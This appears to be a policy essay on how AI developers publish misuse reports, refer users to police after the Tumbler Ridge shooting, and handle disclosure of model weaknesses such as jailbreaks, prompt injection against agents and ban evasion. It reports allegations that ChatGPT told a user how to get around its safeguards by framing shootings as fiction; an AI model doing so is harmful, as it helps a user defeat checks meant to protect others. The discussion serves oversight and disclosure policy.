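A ban is more useful when it comes early. Anthropic caught the commercial platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf during its pilot stage, and found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages against real targets. But the Yemeni weapons group had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude by the time Anthropic banned it. A developer that reports a case should therefore give the dates when the suspicious work began, when it noticed, when it acted and, if known, when the product went into use.

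Anthropic gives none of these for the Mali case. It dates its surveillance cases only as a group, to between January and July 2026. It does not say how it found the consultant's account or whether Claude refused any part of the work. Readers therefore can't tell whether the company acted quickly, which is the main thing they need to know to judge its conduct.

It is also unclear how much surveillance has taken place. Anthropic describes the platform in one passage as monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards and in another as "capable of" surveilling all the networks. Anthropic watched someone write the software, so its evidence is strong on the design but presumably much weaker on daily use in Bamako.

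### How far to trust the reports

Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. The mix of cases confirms this, with nine influence operations, six weapons cases and one scam. It is very unlikely that people use Claude for propaganda nine times as often as for fraud. Threat reports can show that a kind of misuse exists and how it works, but they are nearly useless for estimating how common it is or whether it is growing.

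Totals would help, and one example from Anthropic shows that a brief remark is enough to provide them. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This puts the five biology cases in proportion better than more detail about them could. Anthropic gives no comparable total for surveillance or scams.

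The most thorough counts in these reports concern distillation. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and gives separate totals for four other Chinese companies. The most prominent number in Google's February tracker, more than 100,000 prompts, also comes from an attempt to copy its model. Copying a model takes a huge number of requests, so it may be easier to count than other abuse. But distillation also hurts the developers themselves, and they measure it better than misuse that hurts other people.

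The companies also identify culprits on their own authority. Anthropic accuses named firms and government bodies using account records that outsiders cannot inspect, and the report includes no reply from the French advertising agency. Anthropic sometimes states how confident it is. For example, it had only low confidence that the people behind an operation to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria were contractors rather than Chinese state security itself. OpenAI admitted in June that it could not establish exactly who one group of users worked for. Disclosing this uncertainty is good practice, but readers still have to trust the companies' underlying judgements.

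Outside evidence sometimes supports an attribution. Anthropic's account of the platform aimed at Iran and the Gulf closely matches what the journalism network Forbidden Stories reported about the same vendor in 2023. The match is reassuring, although investigators who know the earlier reporting may be quicker to attribute activity in their own data to that vendor.

Commercial interest is a more awkward problem, because a company that sells protection benefits when its customers are worried. On the day of its November tracker, Google also published a short companion piece, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes one of its security products as protection against such attacks. The February tracker includes an invitation to request a demonstration, placed before the findings. These promotions don't make the findings wrong.

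OpenAI's June report has a subtler conflict of interest. One group of accounts blamed data centres, which OpenAI needs, for higher electricity bills. The other appeared to be connected to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT user data had leaked. OpenAI acknowledged that the debate about data centres is legitimate and that the accounts had linked to genuine news stories. It also rated the activity Category One, with little or no engagement for most posts. Yet it gave this little-noticed campaign its own report, and some readers will have concluded that complaints about data centres are Chinese propaganda, though most Americans who worry about their electricity bills have presumably never seen the posts.

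Anthropic has interests at stake too. It concludes from its biology cases that trusted access programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, and it already runs such programmes. It also reports that nobody misused its newest and most capable models, apart from one distillation case. But it must have known that its surveillance cases would produce headlines like *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Sabin, 2026). Anthropic made quite a few embarrassing disclosures like these, which are more credible than flattering ones.

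A reader can reasonably give the most weight to what a developer reports about activity on its own service, less to its view of who was responsible, and least to claims about effects elsewhere. OpenAI was similarly cautious about a romance scam run from Cambodia. The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI said it could not verify either figure.

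### What others can do with a published case

The best argument for publishing threat reports is that other people can act on them. Misuse often involves several companies' products. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third for pictures. Anthropic could close only the studio's Claude account, so it shared its findings with the other providers.

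In May 2026, Google reported that it had found an attacker with a "zero-day" exploit, one that uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and that it believed AI had helped to develop the exploit. This was the first such case Google had identified. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its early discovery may have prevented that.

Most of these successes came from detection and private tips, and companies could continue both without publishing anything. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, lets its members exchange information about threats and weaknesses. Small developers, newspapers and human rights groups do not belong to it, but they can read public reports, and some can give information back, as All Eyes on Wagner did.

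Publication also lets outsiders notice patterns that no single company has described. In February, OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had described attempts to harass Li Ying, a dissident known online as Teacher Li. In June, it reported that a different group had asked ChatGPT for insults against him. In September, Anthropic reported that accounts it linked to a Chinese cyber police unit had used Claude to monitor politically sensitive posts, and that his account was among those watched. The cases may involve entirely separate offices, but together they are much stronger evidence of sustained official interest in him than any one of them alone.

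### Estimating what nobody has found

If developers compared identifiers such as web domains, payment details and account names, they could search their own services for culprits that other developers had found. They could also estimate how much misuse they are all missing, much as ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the size of animal populations they can't see all at once.

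The following numbers are invented. Suppose one company finds 60 operations in a year, another finds 40, and shared identifiers show that 12 of these are the same. The first company has then found 12 of the second company's 40, or 30%. If it is equally good at finding all other operations, its 60 must be about 30% of the total:

60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200 operations

Between them the companies have found 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different operations, so an estimated 112 have escaped both.

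The calculation assumes independence, meaning that the second company is as likely to find an operation the first company found as any other. This assumption is probably false for several reasons. Some would make the estimate too high and others too low.

Tips between companies make the estimate too low. Suppose the second company knows about 4 of the 12 shared operations only because the first company told it. The second company then found 36 on its own, 8 of which the first also found, and the estimate rises to 60 × 36 ÷ 8 = 270. Large, careless operations also make the estimate too low, because both companies find them easily while careful ones escape both.

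Operations that use only one company's models make the estimate too high. If the consultant in Mali never opened a ChatGPT account, OpenAI could not have found the case. The estimate is also too high if the companies don't recognize that they have reported the same operation. Anthropic numbers its cases, OpenAI gives them names such as "Fish Food", and Google uses its own labels for hacking groups. If the two companies recognized only 6 of their 12 shared operations, their estimate would be 400.

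The two companies would also have to agree on what counts as one operation. Anthropic treats the work of three separate Iranian propaganda institutions as a single case, and another company might have listed three. The lack of common definitions affects every kind of disclosure, but for this estimate the two companies could agree on a rule between themselves. They could then compare their identifiers in private and publish only the two totals, the overlap and the number of matches that began with a tip.

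## When a developer should tell the police about a user

A referral is a developer's report of a particular user to the police or another authority. It is only useful if it arrives early, whereas threat reports, which mostly describe organised groups, reach the public months after the event. A mistaken referral also does more harm than a mistaken threat report, because police may go to the home of someone who was writing a thriller.

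### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of the future Tumbler Ridge shooter without telling the police. She then opened a second account, which the company's system for catching returning users missed. On February 10, 2026, at age 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public, and then reported it to the police.

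OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). In the letter promising changes, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its referral criteria with outside experts "several months" earlier, so probably before the shooting. Rechecking its old bans for violence against the new criteria might have given the company a second chance to report the shooter, but O'Leary did not mention such a check in the letter.

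By late September 2026, OpenAI faced 38 cases in the federal court for northern California over the shooting. Seven came from families, thirty were filed on September 2, and one came from the province and a local school board (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). The province wants to recover what it has spent on policing, health care and replacing the school. It asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police, could have prevented the tragedy (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*).

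The most serious allegation, made in one family's complaint, is that OpenAI's safety team urged management to notify the authorities and the leadership chose only to close the account (Michigan Public, 2026). The thirty September suits accuse executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety, Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, a better-worded threshold would not have helped, because the people applying it had already correctly concluded that the authorities should be notified.

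OpenAI maintains that the account did not meet its threshold at the time. In September it asked the court to dismiss the victims' and families' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The choice of court matters because, according to the families' lawyers, British Columbia law bars the estates of murdered children from claiming damages against OpenAI and prevents most of their relatives from recovering anything (CP24, April 2026). When the province sued, OpenAI had not yet answered the substance of any Tumbler Ridge case. In a Florida case about a different shooting, it has argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

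In the latest ruling, on December 3, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the shooter's chat logs be released on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law as reasons for secrecy, but Corley noted that the police had not asked for it and the province opposed it. The logs may confirm or refute reports in Mother Jones, based partly on unnamed sources, that ChatGPT told the shooter how to get around its safeguards by presenting shootings as fiction. They should also give outsiders a better idea of the information the reviewers had, though not of what they recommended.

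Nobody can yet say whether calling the police would have prevented the attack. About eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, and the police would have needed grounds to act on what the user had typed and a reason to stay interested. But a call would have given them a chance to intervene.

### How "imminent and credible" works as a threshold

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), reviewers can dismiss a case, ban the user or escalate after an automated flag. OpenAI investigates a small number of escalated cases more deeply, using structured criteria, and notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

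A risk is credible if the person seems to mean it and could do it, and imminent if it may happen soon. Requiring both works when someone is about to act, but works badly when a person broods for months. An attack eight months after a ban, for example, is not imminent in any ordinary sense. A reviewer following the rule could therefore believe that a user will probably kill someone one day and still tell nobody.

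Still, there is a decent reason to require the threat to be imminent, because if there is time, someone gentler than a police officer may be able to help. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July 2026 OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. It did not have this option in June 2025. Even now, alerting a parent is not certain to prevent an attack, since the shooter's mother was one of the victims.

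Under its revised criteria, OpenAI can refer a user to the police even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. It kept the word "imminent" but says it would refer the June 2025 account today. Either it now interprets the word loosely, or its experts would see more urgency in the same messages. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can learn little from the published threshold about what the company will do in the next case.

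It is also unclear how consistently OpenAI applies its own standard. In an interview for CIVICUS Lens' *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), Caio Machado, a research fellow at Harvard, pointed out that, according to the lawsuits, OpenAI once locked down its offices and told the San Francisco police about a threat to its staff. Machado concedes that the circumstances differed. An employer knows its address and its local police force, whereas after the Tumbler Ridge shooting OpenAI had to ask provincial officials how to reach the RCMP. The company has since promised Canada a direct point of contact, which is probably one of the more useful reforms.

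### Is a developer like a therapist?

British Columbia's complaint starts from a case about a psychotherapist. In 1969 a student at the University of California told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain the student, but they let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. In 1974 the California Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that a therapist can have a duty to warn the intended victim. In 1976 it restated this as a duty to take reasonable care to protect the victim by warning them, calling the police or taking some other step.

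The case is an awkward precedent for the claim about one telephone call, because Tarasoff's psychologist did call the police.

People do not normally have a legal duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The court made an exception because a therapist has a special relationship with a patient. There is an argument for extending that exception to developers. Users confide in chatbots, and OpenAI had more than a vague suspicion, since its staff had read the messages and found them bad enough to close the account.

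But a therapist has years of training, knows the patient's name and can ask another question, while a reviewer reads text from a stranger. Therapists also tend to owe the duty to a specific person. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court found no duty to warn after a young offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in the neighbourhood. A threat against a school might also create no duty to warn. A stalking victim's suit in California is closer to the therapist's duty, because it alleges that OpenAI knew the stalker was dangerous and failed to warn anyone named in his chats, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

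The analogy is therefore reasonable once a person at the company has read a conversation and judged it dangerous, but it is very weak for the vast majority of conversations, which no person has read. However, if the duty began only with human review, a developer could avoid it by reviewing less. The province also alleges that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly. This claim raises a similar problem, because if it succeeds, a company that never promised anything may be in a safer position than one that did. Legislators can deal with both problems by requiring a reasonable level of monitoring and review from every large developer, which is hard for a court to do in a single case.

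### Why most alarms are false

A detector of violent users will mostly flag innocent people because so few people plan violence, just as a classifier can block more harmless requests than attacks. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a service has 100 million users and one in a million is planning violence. Its system flags 90% of the planners and only 0.01% of everyone else. Human reviewers then keep 90% of the true cases and dismiss 99% of the false ones.

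| | Planning violence | Not planning violence | Share of suspicions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 99,999,900 | n/a |
| After the automated flag | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After human review | 81 | about 100 | 45% |

A company that sent every flag straight to the police would be wrong more than 99% of the time. Reviewing the flags first greatly improves those odds and is practical at this error rate. At half an hour per case, reviewing the 10,090 flags would take about 5,000 hours, or roughly three full-time jobs for a year. If the system wrongly flagged 1% of users instead, the company would have a million cases and need nearly 300 reviewers.

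Reviewers can recognize a novelist, a history student or a bad joke, but they can't catch the ten planners the system never flagged, and in this example they wrongly dismiss nine more. They also can't tell whether the user owns a gun or has a record of violence, which the police may be able to check. Reviewers usually never hear what happened after they dismissed a case, so they have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

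Even after review, more than half of the people referred would be innocent. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the police respond. Quietly checking the firearms records of 181 people seems justified to find 81 would-be attackers, but 181 armed raids would not be.

### Over 200 referrals

OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so this is roughly one referral per million users or fewer. The low rate suggests that OpenAI is not reporting every violent remark to the police, which is mildly reassuring about privacy. The count doesn't show whether OpenAI referred the right people.

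Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the announcement did not break the referrals down by country, report any arrests or charges, or give figures for an earlier quarter. OpenAI wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and cited two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. The farmer, whose lawyer denies his guilt, spent 54 days in custody before his release on August 13. He must therefore have been arrested around June 20, so the referral was probably made before the third quarter began.

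OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. It will include anonymized examples and "relevant data", but the company has not said which data. These are the numbers that would make it informative:

- **Flags:** how many accounts the system flagged for violence, and out of how many active users.
- **Reviews:** how many of these a person read, how long a decision took, and how many ended in a ban without a referral, as the Tumbler Ridge case did.
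- **Referrals:** how many people OpenAI reported, to which countries, and how many of the cases were emergencies.
- **Outcomes:** how many referrals led to no action, a welfare check, an arrest or a conviction, and how many had an unknown result.
- **Errors:** how many referrals the police found groundless, and how many users OpenAI had dismissed or merely banned who later turned violent.
- **Appeals:** how many users contested a ban or a referral, and how many succeeded.

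OpenAI already publishes some figures of this sort. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026, and 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material. It does not list referrals for violence. OpenAI's child-safety reports say it may file several reports about the same user. Referral figures need a similar note, because 200 referrals could concern 200 people or far fewer.

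Outcomes will be the hardest to collect, because the police often have no reason to tell a company what they found. Errors are easier to estimate than they seem. In the invented example, reviewers dismissed about 9,900 flags. If outside threat-assessment experts reread a random 1,000 of these and would have referred one to the police, about ten of the dismissed cases probably deserved a referral. One case is too few for a precise estimate, but the company would learn something about the cases it missed without waiting for a shooting to reveal them.

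### The privacy objection

Even a system that never made a mistake would have to scan everyone's conversations to find a few dangerous people. Many users will have assumed nobody was looking. Al-Sibai reported for the news site Futurism that many people were furious when OpenAI disclosed its practice in the middle of a long blog post about mental health.

Reporting users to the police can also make people less safe. Someone with violent thoughts who expects to be reported may stop talking about them, and so lose a conversation that might have led to a doctor or a friend. OpenAI accepted a version of this argument for suicidal users. It does not automatically refer them to the police, out of respect for their privacy, according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*.

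Mistakes will also affect some groups more than others. Machado cites studies in which some hate-speech detectors disproportionately flagged African American English as offensive, and a threat detector could have the same fault. A police visit can go badly for someone in a mental health crisis. In some countries the police themselves are the danger, as the surveillance cases from China and Mali suggest. In its account of its referral process, OpenAI doesn't say which police forces it would refuse to deal with.

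These are strong reasons against a duty to report all talk of violence. A company penalized only for failing to report would refer every doubtful case to the police, who would then face something like the situation in the second row of the table. The same reasons are weaker against a narrow duty to report grave threats that a trained person has already examined.

Machado's proposals would make such a duty narrower and fairer. The law would set the threshold, so that a company could not quietly move it. People would review every case, sending ambiguous ones to professional threat assessors and imminent threats directly to the police. Users would know in advance when the company may share their conversations, and anyone wrongly flagged could seek redress. Redress requires telling people that they were referred, which could ruin an investigation if done immediately. Notifying them after the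 police close the case would avoid this.

The law should also specify what a referral must contain. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains that investigators received his client's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. It is hard to judge how serious a user was without seeing the chatbot's replies, particularly if those replies encouraged them.

Canada has no binding AI law that settles when a developer should tell the police about a user. British Columbia is suing OpenAI for telling the police too little, while the province's independent privacy commissioner is examining how the company handled personal information.

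## Reporting weaknesses in models, and how much detail to publish

Developers base threat reports and referrals on what they see on their own services, but the person who finds a model weakness is often an outsider who cannot fix it. That person has to decide whom to tell, and everyone who hears about the weakness has to decide how much to pass on.

Software companies have handled reports of flaws for about three decades through coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it, then tells the public after an agreed delay. Most proposals for AI borrow from this practice.

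### How coordinated disclosure works in software

Suppose a researcher discovers that a specially made image file lets an attacker take control of a popular photo editor. Disclosure then usually goes through five steps:

1. The finder confirms the flaw, notes which versions it affects and how to reproduce it, and reports it privately to the vendor, the company that makes the program.
2. The vendor reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and checks whether its other products share it.
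3. The vendor writes a fix, called a patch, and prepares to send it to users, often as an automatic update.
4. A deadline, often about 90 days after the report, limits how long this can take. If the vendor misses it, the finder may publish anyway.
5. The vendor releases the patch with a public notice, usually under a standard reference number, so that users can check whether they are still exposed.

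The deadline gives the finder some leverage. Patches cost money, and a vendor may be tempted to wait if hardly anyone else knows about the flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that disclosure greatly sped up patches. A coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact vendors when several share a flaw or when one doesn't answer. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires software makers to have a disclosure process, and a voluntary United Nations norm encourages states to support responsible reporting.

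### What is different about a model

Coordinated disclosure works best when one vendor is responsible, a patch removes the flaw completely, and anyone can check whether the flaw is still there. Someone who finds a flaw in an AI model can't count on any of these conditions.

A single weakness may affect models from several companies. When this happens in software, it is often because vendors use the same faulty component, and one patch may fix all their products. But when AI models share a weakness, each developer has to reduce it in its own way and at its own pace. The first developer to describe its fix may alert attackers to a method that still works on other companies' models.

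There may also be no complete fix. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. Google wrote in its policy that fully mitigating jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible", and OpenAI wrote that some problems "cannot be fixed directly". A developer can train its model to refuse the reported prompts and use a classifier to flag similar ones, but a reworded version may still succeed. A finder who waits for a complete fix before publishing may therefore never publish.

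A model's answers also vary, so a weakness may appear only some of the time. Suppose a method succeeds in 5% of attempts. The developer changes the model, tries the method 20 times and sees it fail every time. Even if the change did nothing, there would be a 36% chance that all 20 attempts failed (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). With 60 attempts, that chance falls to about 5%. A good report therefore includes the number of attempts as well as the number of successes, so that the developer knows how much testing it needs to do before calling the weakness fixed.

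A company can change a hosted model without users noticing. Longpre and colleagues point out that outsiders may be unable to reproduce a flaw after the company has dealt with it. Someone who found the flaw but didn't record the date and model version may then have trouble proving that it existed.

### One report for every affected developer

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The longest form had 53 fields and the shortest had seven. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight had some arrangement for sharing reports with other organizations. Many AI researchers didn't know the systems existed, and some people posted jailbreaks on social media instead. Only two forms included a question about whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, although recipients need to know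 this to decide which reports to handle first.

The researchers built an open-source alternative, also called FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts. It starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it with bad intent, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are required, but a finder can fill in up to 30. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the system blocks the report and directs the finder to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime.

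FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a standard file that other organizations' software can read. The finder can keep the file or send it to several developers, government agencies and public databases of their choice in one step. If the report names a model, the system adds that model's developer as a recipient. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement in which organizations subscribe to reports with particular labels through a coordination centre. For example, Meta could receive every report labelled with its model Llama 3.3, and a government agency could receive every report about cybersecurity.

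A shared form would save effort for people who find flaws, and several of the organizations that helped design FLARE-AI have committed to connecting to it. However, its makers have tested it only on a small scale, with security researchers who used it to report flaws they had already found. The makers have not yet measured whether it leads people to report more flaws or companies to fix them faster.

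The system also works best when the finder knows which models are affected. Someone who has tested a method only on Claude can't say whether it works on ChatGPT or Gemini. A coordinator that tried each reported method on many models would solve this, but it would need every developer's permission and very good security.

Sending a report to more people makes a leak more likely. If each of 30 recipients had an independent 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 45%. It would be safer to send the full method only to developers whose models it affects, and a short warning to everyone else.

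### Legal protection for good-faith research

Testing a safeguard usually means trying to get past it, which often breaks the developer's rules. According to Stanford HAI, leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited outside safety research, so researchers risked bans or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor. HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other organizations, defines a safe harbor as an organization's statement that it authorizes good-faith research and will not take legal action over it.

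*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) describes security researchers who abandoned work, stockpiled flaws or left the field for fear of anti-hacking laws. After one of them emailed people to warn them of a security incident, police came with machine guns. Stockpiling is particularly bad because the vendor can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about, while attackers may still find it.

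Legal protection for researchers who look for weaknesses in good faith has improved. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer bring criminal charges over good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law, according to CyberScoop. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbor for AI research that companies can adopt. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI weaknesses included some legal protection, compared with 18% of those that didn't mention them.

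A company's promise not to sue researchers binds only that company. A researcher who wants to try one method on five companies' models needs five promises, and none of them would prevent a prosecutor in another country from bringing charges. The promise is also incomplete if the company can still close the researcher's account, which ends a project much more easily than a lawsuit would.

Developers reasonably worry that people caught misusing a model will claim they were testing it. They could reduce this problem by letting researchers register test accounts in advance. In return, researchers would have to limit their testing to what is needed to demonstrate a flaw, leave other people's data alone, and promptly report what they find.

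### What reward programmes leave out

Piao and colleagues found that 40% of the AI companies they studied ran a bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting flaws. Another 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% mentioned AI weaknesses in their policies. Nine companies, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encouraged reports of such weaknesses and explained in some detail what they would accept.

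Companies were most willing to accept reports of flaws that hurt them directly. Nine of the ten policies that mentioned model extraction (stealing a model or its design by querying it) accepted reports about it, but only three of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports about those. One of Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks was that they affect only the user's own session. That makes sense if the user gets the model to swear, but not if the user gets help with a weapon, because the victims would be other people.

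In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) introduced a public bounty for safety problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws, including harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information and ways of evading account bans. It is good that the bounty covers ban evasion, because banned users can return quickly.

The programme also covers prompt injection against a user's agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. This rule spares reviewers a lot of unreliable reports, but success rate alone is a poor measure of danger. If 10,000 agents read a web page that hijacked 5% of them, the attacker would control about 500 agents. OpenAI should consider how many people an attack could reach as well as how often it works.

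OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks, but the company invites selected researchers to look for serious ones. In July 2026, it doubled its top reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats its whole biological safety test (OpenAI, 2026). Separating the two programmes is defensible, because a public reward for every jailbreak would give reviewers too many trivial reports to handle. But someone who finds a serious jailbreak without an invitation has no clear way to claim a reward.

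OpenAI may pay for other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition is a mistake if the purpose is to learn about danger, because it discourages reports of weaknesses with no clear fix. Those are the weaknesses that other developers and regulators most need to know about. A developer can decline to pay for such reports and still ask for them, acknowledge them and pass them on.

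### When a developer finds flaws in other people's software

Developers also use their own models to find flaws in software made by others. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer checks every finding, including those made by an automated system. OpenAI then reports the flaw privately to the vendor, or to the maintainers if the software is open source, and checks whether it uses the affected software itself.

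OpenAI usually publishes a flaw only if the recipient of its report consents. It makes exceptions if, for example, attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the recipient doesn't respond or act diligently, or the law requires publication. Unlike many people who find flaws, OpenAI doesn't commit to a deadline.

There is a good argument for this flexibility, because an AI system may find flaws faster than a few volunteers can repair them. A 90-day limit on hundreds of simultaneous reports could make flaws public before anyone had time to fix them. But a large software company with paid engineers doesn't need the same flexibility, and without a deadline it has less reason to hurry. OpenAI could set a firm limit for commercial vendors and a flexible one for volunteers. It could also publish the number of unresolved reports and their age, which would reveal delays without exposing any particular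 flaw.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

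The companies wrote that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery differently. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication helped cryptographers without putting anyone at risk.

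The December disclosure came in stages. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported on December 2 that three US government bodies had announced unspecified discoveries by AI companies. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. It took three more days for a joint statement to distinguish these findings from unrelated research that Anthropic had already published.

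By then, a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (CyberScoop, 2026) called the process "messy and confusing" and described online fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

The security researcher Christopher Soghoian, one of the critics, argued in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that panic could lead to a rushed migration, which would cost more than a planned one and could take down important systems. Meanwhile, experts were trying to work out from the NSA's guidance which algorithms were affected, and one cited an unnamed source. If they guessed correctly, the secrecy did more to keep the answer from ordinary system owners than from skilled attackers.

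It is also unclear who should make such decisions. No vendor can patch a mathematical method for everyone. The US government was a sensible first recipient because it sets widely used standards and can warn the operators of critical systems. But the NSA also breaks codes, so it may sometimes benefit from keeping a weakness secret. The government has a process for deciding whether to disclose flaws it discovers, but Soghoian thinks the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. There is no public evidence that the NSA exploited these weaknesses, and it urged people to move to safer algorithms. Still, people in every country rely on the same cryptography, and their governments had no evident say in what the companies disclosed.

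The companies also gave no date or condition for publishing more. They could promise to name the algorithms once most critical systems have migrated or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. Because they withheld the discovery dates, outsiders can't check whether they reported the weaknesses "promptly".

### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Both the company and its critics borrowed arguments from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that these arguments don't always apply to AI and proposed a way to judge each case.

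How much publication helps attackers depends partly on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. It helps people of middling ability most, because they can apply a method but couldn't have discovered it. How much it helps defenders depends partly on how much they would learn from it, how many more people would work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard that solution would be to spread.

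It is often better to publish software flaws, because vendors can write patches within weeks and deliver them automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. The only complete fix was to stop using master keys, so building owners worldwide would have had to change their locks by hand.

Many misuses of AI are closer to the lock problem because they exploit social habits. For example, criminals have used an artificial copy of a chief executive's voice to deceive a company over the phone, and nobody can patch people's tendency to trust a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, more often than publishing software flaws does. They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should instead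 ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow.

A simple calculation shows how the main parts of Shevlane and Dafoe's framework interact, though they don't put numbers on it themselves. Suppose attackers have a chance *q* of finding a weakness on their own, and fixing it takes *W* weeks if the finder keeps it private and *P* weeks if the finder publishes it. Withholding it then exposes people for *q* × *W* weeks on average and publishing it exposes them for *P* weeks, so publishing is better if *P* is smaller than *q* × *W*. The numbers below are invented.

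| Weakness | Chance attackers find it anyway | Weeks to fix in private | Weeks to fix after publication | Weeks exposed if withheld | Weeks exposed if published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw, slow vendor | 30% | 50 | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| Software flaw, vendor with a deadline | 30% | 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Jailbreak with no fix, over one year | 30% | 52 | 52 | 16 | 52 |
| Widely used cryptography | 30% | 100 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
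| The same, with more capable attackers | 70% | 100 | 60 | 70 | 60 |

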